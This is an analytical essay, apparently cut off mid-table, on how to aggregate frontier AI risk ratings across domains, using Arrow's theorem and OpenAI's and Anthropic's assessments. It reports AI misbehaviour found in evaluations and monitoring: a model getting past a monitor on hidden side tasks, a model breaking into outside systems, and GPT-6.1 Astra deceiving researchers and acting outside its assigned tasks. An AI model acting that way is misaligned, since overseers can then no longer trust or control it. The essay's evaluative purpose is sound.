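# Combining biological, cyber, autonomy and misalignment risks into one overall judgment

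## The four risk domains and what an overall verdict has to say

A frontier AI self-assessment is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models judges how far its own systems could contribute to a catastrophe on the scale of an engineered pandemic or the destabilisation of whole states. Companies began to publish the policies behind these assessments in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit that act and the European Union's Code of Practice.

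Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes two kinds of self-assessment. A system card accompanies each new model and covers only that model. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. The first under its current policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. Outsiders check some of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one part of the August edition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own text, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

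Developers divide catastrophic risks from AI into domains and assess each one separately; four domains matter here. Biological risk is the risk that someone uses a model to turn a pathogen into a weapon (most developers also include chemical weapons). Cyber risk is the risk that someone uses a model to attack computer systems. Autonomy risk comes from AI that does long, consequential work by itself, especially AI research, whether or not its goals are bad. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model acts against the intentions of its developers and users.

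An overall verdict can combine only the risk domains a developer lists, and developers differ in which domains they list and what they call them. Anthropic puts misalignment under "autonomy threat model 1" and automated research under "autonomy threat model 2". In METR's survey, Google DeepMind's policy has an entry for misalignment and OpenAI's does not. Anthropic tests cyber capabilities for its system cards but leaves cyber out of the core threat models in its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that odd, though he granted the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own to be included.

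### What the evidence looks like

The most direct biological evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people given the model with people given only the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The corresponding increase in probability depends on the internet-only group's success rate. If 10% of that group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% with the model; if 50% had, it would mean about 82%.

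In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and then grade that help. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the grades run from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights typical of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave a median grade of 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. On two automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 at which Anthropic considers a result notable. Anthropic concluded that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel one.

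For cyber, the typical test is an exploit task. ExploitBench, for example, presents 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and uses 16 flags to mark progress from a crash to full control. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 flags per attempt. Anthropic also places the model in one of two tiers. A Tier 1 model helps with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. Tier 2 is for models that run whole operations by themselves and develop new offensive methods. Mythos 5.1 is in Tier 1, though Anthropic says it is getting closer to Tier 2. AISI prefers to measure cyber ability by how long an expert would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

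Autonomy evidence is about research work. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as a sustained doubling of pace caused by AI. Its CoBench test gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace the staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that. On the company's general capability index, which fixes an older model at 130, Mythos 5.1 stands at 161.98, with a confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's experience of using the model in their daily work, where it did not seem close to replacing them. METR (2026) similarly judged that the successor,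 Claude Mythos 5.2, is a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but probably cannot fully automate AI research.

Misalignment evidence is the most mixed. In a behavioural audit, which grades a model's conduct across many staged situations, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. This result ranks the models but doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Monitoring of real use inside Anthropic found the model working around its restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. In a test of hidden side tasks, it got past the monitor in up to 22% of attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts and reports four cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests.

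No formula turns these into a rating. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues for its misalignment rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its list of threats is sufficient. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but disagrees with the one about the list of threats.

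An assessor combining the domains has to work with an odds ratio, a panel's median grade, a number of flags, a multiple of research speed and a count of break-ins. Converting them to percentages makes matters worse. A result of 11.80 flags out of 16 becomes 74%, and 0.87 on a virology task becomes 87%, but this does not show that the model is more dangerous in biology. Comparing each result with the developer's own threshold is not much better. The 0.80 threshold in virology marks a capability that deserves attention, while the 85% threshold in CoBench is a minimum for replacing an entire research staff, so passing the first test and failing the second does not show which danger is greater.

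The biological and cyber tests measure what a malicious person could get out of a model, while the audit measures how the model behaves of its own accord. Expressing all the results in one unit would require estimating, for each domain, how often a dangerous attempt would occur, how often it would succeed against the safeguards, and how much harm would follow, none of which the tests measure.

### Ratings, residual risk and rules

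Developers usually give each domain a rating, which is a named level such as low, moderate or high. Microsoft's policy, which METR excerpts, has four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For weapons of mass destruction, a model gets a medium rating if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It gets a high rating if it gives meaningful help to a moderately skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a novel one.

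Levels of this sort form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. High is worse than medium, but the scale does not show whether the step from medium to high is bigger than the step from low to medium, or whether "high" in biology is equivalent to "high" in cyber.

Microsoft's levels grade what a model can do, while Anthropic's ratings grade residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, so the two can differ widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access. On most interfaces, the earlier Fable 5.1's safeguards passed flagged cyber requests to an older model, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave attackers nothing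 beyond what the older model already offered.

Residual risk can also change while the model stays the same. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological safeguards that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company retroactively worsened its rating for known weapons. The Next Web's headline gives the scale of the gap: *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

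An overall verdict is a single statement about the catastrophic risk of a model or a developer as a whole. An aggregation rule is the procedure for reaching that verdict from the findings on each domain. It matters a lot whether the rule allows compensation, which means that a good result in one domain can make up for a bad one in another. A degree based on average marks allows compensation, while a driving test that a candidate fails for one dangerous mistake does not.

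### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask for an overall verdict may want to know whether the developer is allowed to release this model, whether the total risk is tolerable, or whether risk is rising, and these questions can have different answers.

The release question is about how much risk releasing one particular model would add. If a new model is hardly more capable than the one already on sale, releasing it adds little risk, even if both are dangerous.

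Whether the total risk is tolerable depends on everything the developer does, including its use of models it never releases. In August, Anthropic had a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it meant to keep for internal use. No release decision would cover that model, but the misalignment domain concerns misaligned models working inside AI companies. Anthropic also distinguishes marginal risk, which its systems add on top of other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company can therefore accurately report a small marginal risk even when the absolute risk is intolerable.

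Comparing two assessments is not enough to show whether risk is rising, because ratings change for several reasons. In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and from misalignment "very low but not negligible"; by August both were "low". For misalignment, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less sure. For automated research, it reported less confidence, partly because models had outgrown its most concrete tests and partly because it saw early signs of acceleration. It raised the biological rating because the February assessment had been mistaken. Of these reasons, only the signs of acceleration are straightforward evidence of growing danger. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with all three ratings higher than in February, which is consistent if the release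 added little risk.

### Why not leave it at four findings?

The simplest reason for a single verdict is that a developer must either release a model or not. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies. A developer that releases a model after reaching a finding in each of the four domains has combined those findings somehow. If it hasn't written down the rule it used, outsiders can't check the rule or notice when it changes. Boards and regulators also want an overall conclusion, and the EU Code of Practice calls for an overall determination of whether the risks are acceptable.

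Allocating staff is another reason to assess the four domains together. The same safety engineers could improve biological filters or build monitors for misaligned behaviour, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists ranking risk-reduction efforts among the purposes of risk management. Such decisions don't strictly require an overall verdict, because a manager can know where the next ten engineers would reduce risk most without a figure for the total risk.

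One argument against an overall verdict is that it hides information readers need. "Moderate overall" doesn't tell them what to do, because the risks need different remedies, such as filters and access controls for biology and monitoring and audits for misalignment. A combined verdict also hides disputes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. If the ratings are listed separately, a reader can see which one is disputed and discount it. In a single score, the disputed rating still affects the result, but the reader can't see how. Such disputes will be common, since Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without stable scientific consensus. A formula with several adjustable parts also gives developers more ways to weaken the assessment, and Mowshowitz expects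 them to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

These are good reasons to publish the four findings next to any verdict, but weaker reasons to omit the verdict, because the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. In its February report, Anthropic rates each threat model and then briefly concludes that the risks are low for each and that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

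### Models A and B

Two fictitious models show how the choice of rule affects the overall verdict. Model A is rated high in biology and low in the other three domains. Model B is rated moderate in all four. The ratings describe residual risk, and the percentages are the yearly chances of a catastrophe in each domain, for rules that need probabilities.

| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
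| Biology | high (3%) | moderate (1%) |
| Cyber | low (0.1%) | moderate (1%) |
| Autonomy | low (0.1%) | moderate (1%) |
| Misalignment | low (0.1%) | moderate (1%) |

The numbers, like the models, are invented, and they aren't based on any developer's scale. Moderate risk is ten times low risk, but high risk is only three times moderate risk, and nobody could have worked out those ratios from the words alone. The numbers also don't measure how much harm each catastrophe would do.

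## What follows when ratings in different domains cannot be compared

One model is clearly more dangerous than another if it is at least as dangerous in every domain and more dangerous in at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance. It needs no common unit because it compares ratings only within the same domain. Anthropic's three ratings all rose between February and September, so the later set dominates the earlier one, regardless of how a step in biology compares with a step in misalignment.

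Models A and B are harder. A has the higher rating in biology and B has the higher rating in the other three domains, so neither dominates. Such pairs are common. With three levels and four domains there are 81 possible sets of ratings, which make 3,240 pairs. Dominance orders 1,215 of them, or 37.5%, and a fifth domain would cut the share to about 26%. (Real models probably do somewhat better than this, since a more capable model tends to be more dangerous in several domains at once.)

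### Arrow's theorem, with domains as the voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how the rankings of many voters could become one ranking. The same question arises when the rankings come from criteria instead of people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. Here the four risk domains take the place of the voters, and the models take the place of the candidates. Arrow's conditions then become:

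- Unrestricted ratings: the rule works whatever ratings the models turn out to have. (Arrow's name for this is "unrestricted domain", with "domain" in its mathematical sense.)
- Complete ranking: the rule puts all the models in order of danger, with ties allowed but no cycles.
- Unanimity: if every domain ranks one model as more dangerous than another, the overall ranking does too.
- No dictator: there is no single domain whose strict rankings always prevail, whatever the other domains show.
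- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how each domain ranks those two, and not on any third model.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions once there are at least three models and two domains. A rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship must therefore have a dictator. If the dictator is biology, the other domains matter at most when two models tie on biology. A model with a low biology rating and high ratings everywhere else would count as safer than one with a moderate biology rating and low ratings everywhere else. Under the worst-domain rule, by contrast, the deciding domain can change from model to model.

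Counting domains works when an assessor compares only two models. B is more dangerous than A in three domains and less dangerous in one, so B is judged more dangerous overall. Problems arise when a third model is added, as another invented example shows.

| Domain | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | high | moderate | low |
| Cyber | low | high | moderate |
| Autonomy | moderate | low | high |
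| Misalignment | low | low | low |

C is more dangerous than D in two of the three domains where they differ. The same is true of D compared with E and of E compared with C, so the ranking is circular. Calling the three models equal because each has one high rating, one moderate and two low would assume that "high" in biology is as bad as "high" in cyber, and we don't have that comparison.

Cycles like this occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using a majority vote across measures of accuracy and efficiency. They found cycles in 51 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. Other rules can also produce cycles. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025)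 proved that any rule meeting Arrow's other conditions produces a cycle through every alternative for some set of rankings.

### Why only one domain can decide

The ratings give only the order within each domain, so an assessor can write them as any numbers that keep this order, chosen separately for each domain. The overall ranking must be the same whichever numbers the assessor chooses.

Suppose the assessor scores low, moderate and high as 0, 1 and 2 in every domain and adds up the scores. Model A gets 2 and model B gets 4. If the scores for biology are changed to 0, 1 and 10, the levels stay in the same order, but A gets 10 and B still gets 4. The ratings give no reason to prefer either set of scores, so the sum cannot show which model is more dangerous.

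Weighting the domains doesn't fix this. If biology and cyber both have some weight, a large enough number for "high" in biology puts A on top, and a large enough number for "moderate" in cyber puts B on top. The ranking doesn't depend on the numbers chosen only if one domain has all the weight.

This stretching of scales is central to a general proof by d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. They first show that a rule meeting the conditions must rank two models in the same order as some weighted sum of their ratings, whenever the two sums differ. They then stretch the scales to show that only one domain can have a weight above zero.

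Better measurement within each domain does not solve the problem either. Suppose an assessor could show that in cyber the step from moderate to high is twice the step from low to moderate. Comparing two steps takes at least three measurements, but independence restricts the rule to two models at a time, so the rule cannot use this finding. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, credit this point to the economist Amartya Sen. A finer scale for cyber, such as AISI's measure in hours of expert work, would therefore still not make cyber ratings comparable with biology ratings.

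### Whether the conditions suit risk assessment

Independence is the most disputed condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little has been written to justify it. One defence is that rules that violate it reward strategic voting. Although risk domains don't vote strategically, a developer could similarly manipulate the result through its choice of which models to compare.

Under the Borda count, adding other models to a comparison can reverse the order of two models. In each domain, a model gets one point for every model it is more dangerous than and half a point for every tie. With only A and B in the comparison, A gets 1 point and B gets 3. If five models with high ratings in all four domains are added, A ties with all of them in biology and rises to 3.5, while B stays at 3. A now ranks as more dangerous than B, although neither model's ratings have changed. Gordienko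 and colleagues found that adding a single model produced reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 exam subjects.

The Borda count still has some merit. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes it as a guess at the size of the steps between ranks when only the order is known. It counts every step as equal because there is no reason to think any one step is larger than another. If a regulator fixed the set of comparison models in advance, developers couldn't choose models that favored them, but the guess would still depend on which models were in the set.

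A voter could have ranked the candidates differently, but the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way, so a rule for weighing criteria need not handle every possible ranking. Her argument is less convincing for risk domains, because a developer writes its framework before testing the models and doesn't know what the tests will find. Arrow required voting methods to handle every possible ranking for the same reason, as voters' preferences are unknown when someone picks the method.

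A rule may not need to handle every combination of rankings, if some never occur. Gordienko and colleagues think it is unreasonable to assume that benchmarks can produce any combination of rankings, because the measures are systematically related. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness, which means the models can be lined up so that each measure has one best spot and results get worse on either side. Majority voting among the measures then gives no cycles if their number is odd. The pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures the researchers examined. With four domains, ties could still cause trouble, but adding a fixed fifth ranking as a tie-breaker deals with that.

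If general capability drove all four risks, models lined up by capability would show this pattern. That assumption is doubtful for residual risk, because a new filter can lower the biology rating without changing the misalignment rating. Majority voting also has a weakness under any pattern of ratings, because the result depends on how the developer divides up the risks. If the developer split biology into four domains, for known and novel biological and chemical weapons, and A was rated higher than B in each, A would beat B by four to three.

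Arrow thought the framework useful for criteria, and with Hervé Raynaud he applied it to industrial decisions in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986). They looked for "prudent" rankings, which may override a majority of the criteria but keep the largest majority they override as small as possible. This is a sensible compromise when some majorities are much larger than others. It can't settle the order of C, D and E, because no majority there is larger than two to one and every possible order overrides at least one of that size.

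Engineers often use multi-attribute utility theory to set scales and weights for different criteria. These are derived from the decision-maker's choices between options that differ on several criteria at once, so the decision-maker must already be able to say which option is better overall. An assessor who could do that for two sets of biological, cyber, autonomy and misalignment ratings wouldn't need a rule for combining them.

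The most important difference from voting is that harms in different risk domains can in principle be compared. Arrow ruled out comparisons between people because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. That objection does not apply to risk domains, since deaths from a pandemic and deaths from an attack on a power grid are the same kind of thing, even if nobody can predict how many there would be. Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from those that would make sense but for which the information is missing, and risk assessors mostly face the second kind. The theorem still applies to a rule that uses only the ratings, but it gives no reason to think that better evidence would be useless.

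### What each kind of comparison permits

Sen escaped Arrow's result by giving the rule more information. Economists in this tradition define each kind of comparability by the changes of scale that must leave the ranking unchanged. If fewer changes have to meet this condition, the numbers carry more information and more rules become possible. The results below still assume unrestricted scores, a complete ranking and independence.

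Comparable levels mean that "high" in biology is as bad as "high" in cyber. Formally, an assessor may replace every score *s* by *f*(*s*), where *f* is increasing and is the same for all domains. According to Roberts, the overall ranking then follows a single domain, chosen either by name or by its position when the domains are sorted from most to least dangerous. If the names of the domains must not matter, the domain has to be chosen by position. Comparable levels therefore permit ranking by the worst domain, but they also permit ranking by the second-worst, third-worst or safest. If system A is rated high in one domain and low in the other three, and system B is rated moderate in all four, A is more dangerous by the first of these rules and B is more dangerous by the other three.

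d’Aspremont and Gevers gave the exact conditions for a refined form of it in 1977. Besides comparable levels and independence, their list requires that dominance always counts, that domains are interchangeable, that a domain in which no model differs from any other has no influence, and that the rule doesn't look at the safest domain first. Only one rule is left. It compares the worst domains, and if those tie it goes on to the second-worst, and so on. Economists call it leximin, because their scales run from bad to good. For people, the ban on looking first at the best-off is a matter of fairness. Domains have no claim to fair treatment, so a developer would have to defend it on grounds of caution.

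Many developers use the same words for risk levels in every domain, but the levels are comparable only if those words mean the same thing throughout. If they do, shared grades can escape Arrow's result. For instance, a rule that ranks by the median grade meets suitably adapted versions of all five conditions when the number of voters is odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the thresholds for the grades may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's result applies.

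When steps are comparable, an assessor can compare the size of a rise in biology with that of a rise in cyber, but can't tell whether the two started from the same level. Each score *s* in domain *i* can be replaced with *aᵢ* + *bs*, where the starting point *aᵢ* can differ between domains but the positive factor *b* is the same for all. If dominance always counts and domains are interchangeable, the rule must be a plain sum. If domains are not interchangeable, unanimity and continuity (no sudden jumps in the ranking when scores change slightly) lead to weighted sums, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

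An assessor who knows only which steps are larger may not be able to tell which model has the higher total. If the invented percentages for A and B are treated as scores, moving from B to A adds 2 points in biology and removes 0.9 in each of the other three domains. The biology step is the largest, but the other three add up to 2.7, so B has the higher total. If those three steps were small enough, A would have the higher total, even though the order of the steps would be the same. Roberts shows that if a rule may use only the order of the steps between the two models it is comparing, it can give equal weight to two domains and must ignore all the others.

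Ratio scales without comparability have a true zero in each domain but no common unit. "Three times as likely" is meaningful within biology or within cyber, but one unit of biology has no fixed value in units of cyber. Each score *s* in domain *i* may therefore be replaced by *bᵢs*, where *bᵢ* is a positive factor chosen separately for each domain. If all scores are above zero, taking logarithms turns these factors into shifts of the starting point, so the result on weighted sums applies to the logarithms. With unanimity and continuity, the rule must rank models by a product of the scores, each raised to a power that serves as its weight.

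With equal powers, A's product is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003 and B's is 1, so B is more dangerous. Biology would need a power more than 6.3 times that of each other domain to reverse this. The advantage of products is that the ranking doesn't depend on the unknown harm of each kind of catastrophe. If a biological catastrophe were a hundred times worse than assumed, both products would grow by the same factor and the order would stay the same.

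Multiplying risk scores lets a tenfold fall in one domain cancel a tenfold rise in another, even when the first risk is much smaller. Suppose a model's biological risk rose from 3% to 30% while its cyber risk fell from 0.1% to 0.01%. The product would be unchanged, although the chance of a catastrophe would be far higher. Multiplying also requires every score to be positive. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof of Tsui and Weymark's theorem that, if scores can also be negative, the only continuous rules that respect unanimity follow a single domain. Negative scores are possible in practice, because a model that helps defenders more than attackers would lower overall cyber risk.

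| What the assessor can compare | Changes of scale that must not matter | Rules permitted | More dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order within each domain | A separate increasing function for each domain | One domain decides | A if it is biology, otherwise B |
| Levels across domains | One increasing function for all | One domain decides, chosen by name or position | A by worst domain, B by any other position |
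| Steps across domains | *aᵢ* + *bs* | Weighted sums | B with equal weights |
| Ratios within each domain, all scores positive | *bᵢs* | Products of powers | B with equal powers |

If both levels and steps are comparable, a developer can use the worst-domain rule, a sum, or a rule in between, such as working out the total under several sets of weights and using the highest. Roberts points out that none of these rules can take account of whether things are going well or badly in absolute terms, because adding the same amount to every score makes no difference. A developer that wanted to be more cautious once risks passed some absolute level would need a scale with a fixed zero and unit.

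There is a dispute about whether changes of scale are the right test. If every biology score doubles, the unit may have changed or the danger may have doubled, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Nebel's later work replaces the numbers with the properties they represent, which keeps real changes separate from changes of unit. This matters most for the argument for multiplying scores, which treats a hundredfold increase in the harm of a pandemic as if it were a change of unit.

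### No common unit, or no comparison at all

The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if there is no common unit for measuring them. They are incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Things that lack a common unit can still be comparable. For example, a model that could help an amateur start a pandemic is more dangerous than one that could only deface a few websites, even if biological and cyber risks have no common unit.

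A and B are closer than that, and an assessor might be unwilling to call either one more dangerous. The small-improvement argument, which Chang and other philosophers have used, tests whether they are equally dangerous. Let A′ be the same as A except that its biological risk is 2.9% instead of 3%. A′ is safer than A by dominance, so if A and B were equally dangerous, A′ would also be safer than B. But an assessor who couldn't choose between A and B is unlikely to think that a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point makes A′ safer than B. If A′ really isn't safer than B, then A and B are not equally dangerous. Since neither is more dangerous either, A is not more dangerous than B, less dangerous than B, or equally dangerous.

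One answer is that the assessor doesn't know how the two compare. Someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher won't be helped by a metre of extra soil on one of them, although both hills have definite heights. Chang concludes instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For A and B, ignorance is the more likely explanation, because the ratings leave out how much harm each catastrophe would do, and an improvement of 0.1 points is small next to that uncertainty.

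If some models really are incomparable, Arrow's theorem no longer applies. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) defines a tie as a case where each option is at least as good as the other, and noncomparability as a case where neither is. It also points out that the impossibility requires something weaker than a complete ranking: if one model is more dangerous than another, then any third model must be less dangerous than the first or more dangerous than the second. A, A′ and B break this requirement, because A is more dangerous than A′ while B is unranked against both. Dominance breaks it in the same way and meets all of Arrow's conditions except the complete ranking, but it leaves A and B unranked.

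An assessor who merely lacks information can rank more pairs of options than dominance allows. Sen proposed ranking two options only when every scale that fits the available evidence gives the same order. In his example, we can accept without a precise scale that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. For A and B, suppose a biological catastrophe would do *k* times as much harm as a catastrophe in any of the other three domains. Multiplying the chances by the harm gives 3*k* + 0.3 for A and *k* + 3 for B, so A is more dangerous whenever *k* is above 1.35. Experts who disagreed about whether *k* was 2 or 10 could still agree that A was more dangerous. If some of them thought *k* might be 1, A and B would remain unranked.

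## Letting the worst domain decide

If "high" is equally bad in every domain, the simplest rule for an overall verdict is to take the highest rating found in any of them. This is the worst-domain rule. With ratings *r₁* to *r₄* for the four domains, all on the same ordered scale, the overall rating is

*R* = max(*r₁*, *r₂*, *r₃*, *r₄*).

Model A has one high rating, so it is rated high overall. Model B has four moderate ratings, so it is rated moderate overall, and A is rated more dangerous than B. A is safer than B in the other three domains, but this doesn't affect the result because, under this rule, lower risk in one domain can't offset higher risk in another.

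### OpenAI's overall score

OpenAI once published overall scores of this kind. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four domains: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Misalignment was not a separate domain, and tests of deception came under persuasion. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each domain, both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if its overall score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below.

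A single domain was enough to trigger these commitments. OpenAI (2023) explained that capabilities in different domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so acting when any one of them became dangerous was safer than waiting for all of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* from 2024 states the rule and applies it. OpenAI rated three domains low risk. In cybersecurity, it gave the model ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, and the model solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In autonomy, the model failed all 100 trials of tasks that required it to copy itself and acquire resources from start to finish. The biological rating was based partly on a trial in which experts and novices answered questions about making a biological threat, some with the internet and some with GPT-4o.

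Persuasion was the exception. OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbots on political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, and text narrowly crossed OpenAI's preregistered threshold for medium risk. Speech was rated low risk. In a study with over 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with people.

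OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews these assessments, recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion before safeguards, which made GPT-4o medium overall. That overall rating depended on a narrow result for text, since persuasion by speech and the other three domains were all rated low. It did not affect the release, because OpenAI's policy allowed the company to release both low and medium models.

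OpenAI dropped the overall score in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for each domain separately. It also drops the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work, and keeps only High and Critical. OpenAI explains the removal of those levels in the change log, which has no entry for the overall score. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions that the old scorecard had become a "Capabilities Report", which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold.

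The same revision removed persuasion. OpenAI now reserves the framework for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It concluded that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, and argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. If OpenAI had made only this change a year earlier, GPT-4o's overall rating would have been low instead of medium, with no change to the model.

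The 2025 framework still mentions "overall risk" in one important place. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework gives no method for judging whether it would.

OpenAI still rates domains separately. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. That rating alone required stronger safeguards.

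OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement on its safety practices published on 18 November, is organised by stage, from research to use by employees to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The outlet also lists separate ratings for the two models OpenAI released that month. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High in AI self-improvement.

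Persuasion has partly returned as a risk area for legal reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to explain its compliance with EU and Californian rules, and it includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks covered. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A single domain can still decide the outcome when there is no overall score. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model had fallen slightly short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and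 acted outside its assigned tasks.

All of these are misalignment findings. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help, but did not go ahead with the release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI described the model in the November statement as one of several it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

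The decision is a good example of one domain acting as a veto, but the worst-domain rule can only include domains that someone has rated, and the 2025 framework does not rate misalignment. A model rated High or Critical in one of the framework's three rated domains may need safeguards against misalignment, but those safeguards don't add a misalignment rating. If OpenAI had still been publishing the highest of its ratings, the score for GPT-6.1 Astra would have been the same whether or not the model had deceived anyone.

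### Why use the worst domain

The best argument for the worst-domain rule is that safety in one domain doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe in another. A model that can help an amateur start a pandemic is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking. Unlike the worst-domain rule, a rule that lets low risk in one domain offset high risk in another has to limit the offset to avoid calling such a model safe.

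Letting the worst domain decide also requires little information. The assessor has to know that each level means the same thing in every domain, as the previous section explained, but not how much worse "high" is than "moderate". The rule has no weights that a developer could adjust to improve its verdict.

How a developer divides up the risks matters less than under majority voting. If a developer splits biology into four domains, A's overall rating stays the same as long as the highest of the four new ratings is still "high". OpenAI's persuasion result fits this pattern, since a medium rating for text and a low one for speech gave a medium rating for the domain.

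When the worst domain decides, adding a domain can raise the overall risk rating but never lower it. A developer that wants a lower rating therefore has a reason to leave domains off its list or remove them. The obvious remedy is for someone else to write the list, or at least for the developer to report, whenever it changes the list, what the rating would have been under the old one.

### Does "high" mean the same everywhere?

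OpenAI's 2023 definitions allow a direct check of whether its levels were comparable. The table gives them in simplified form.

| Domain | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
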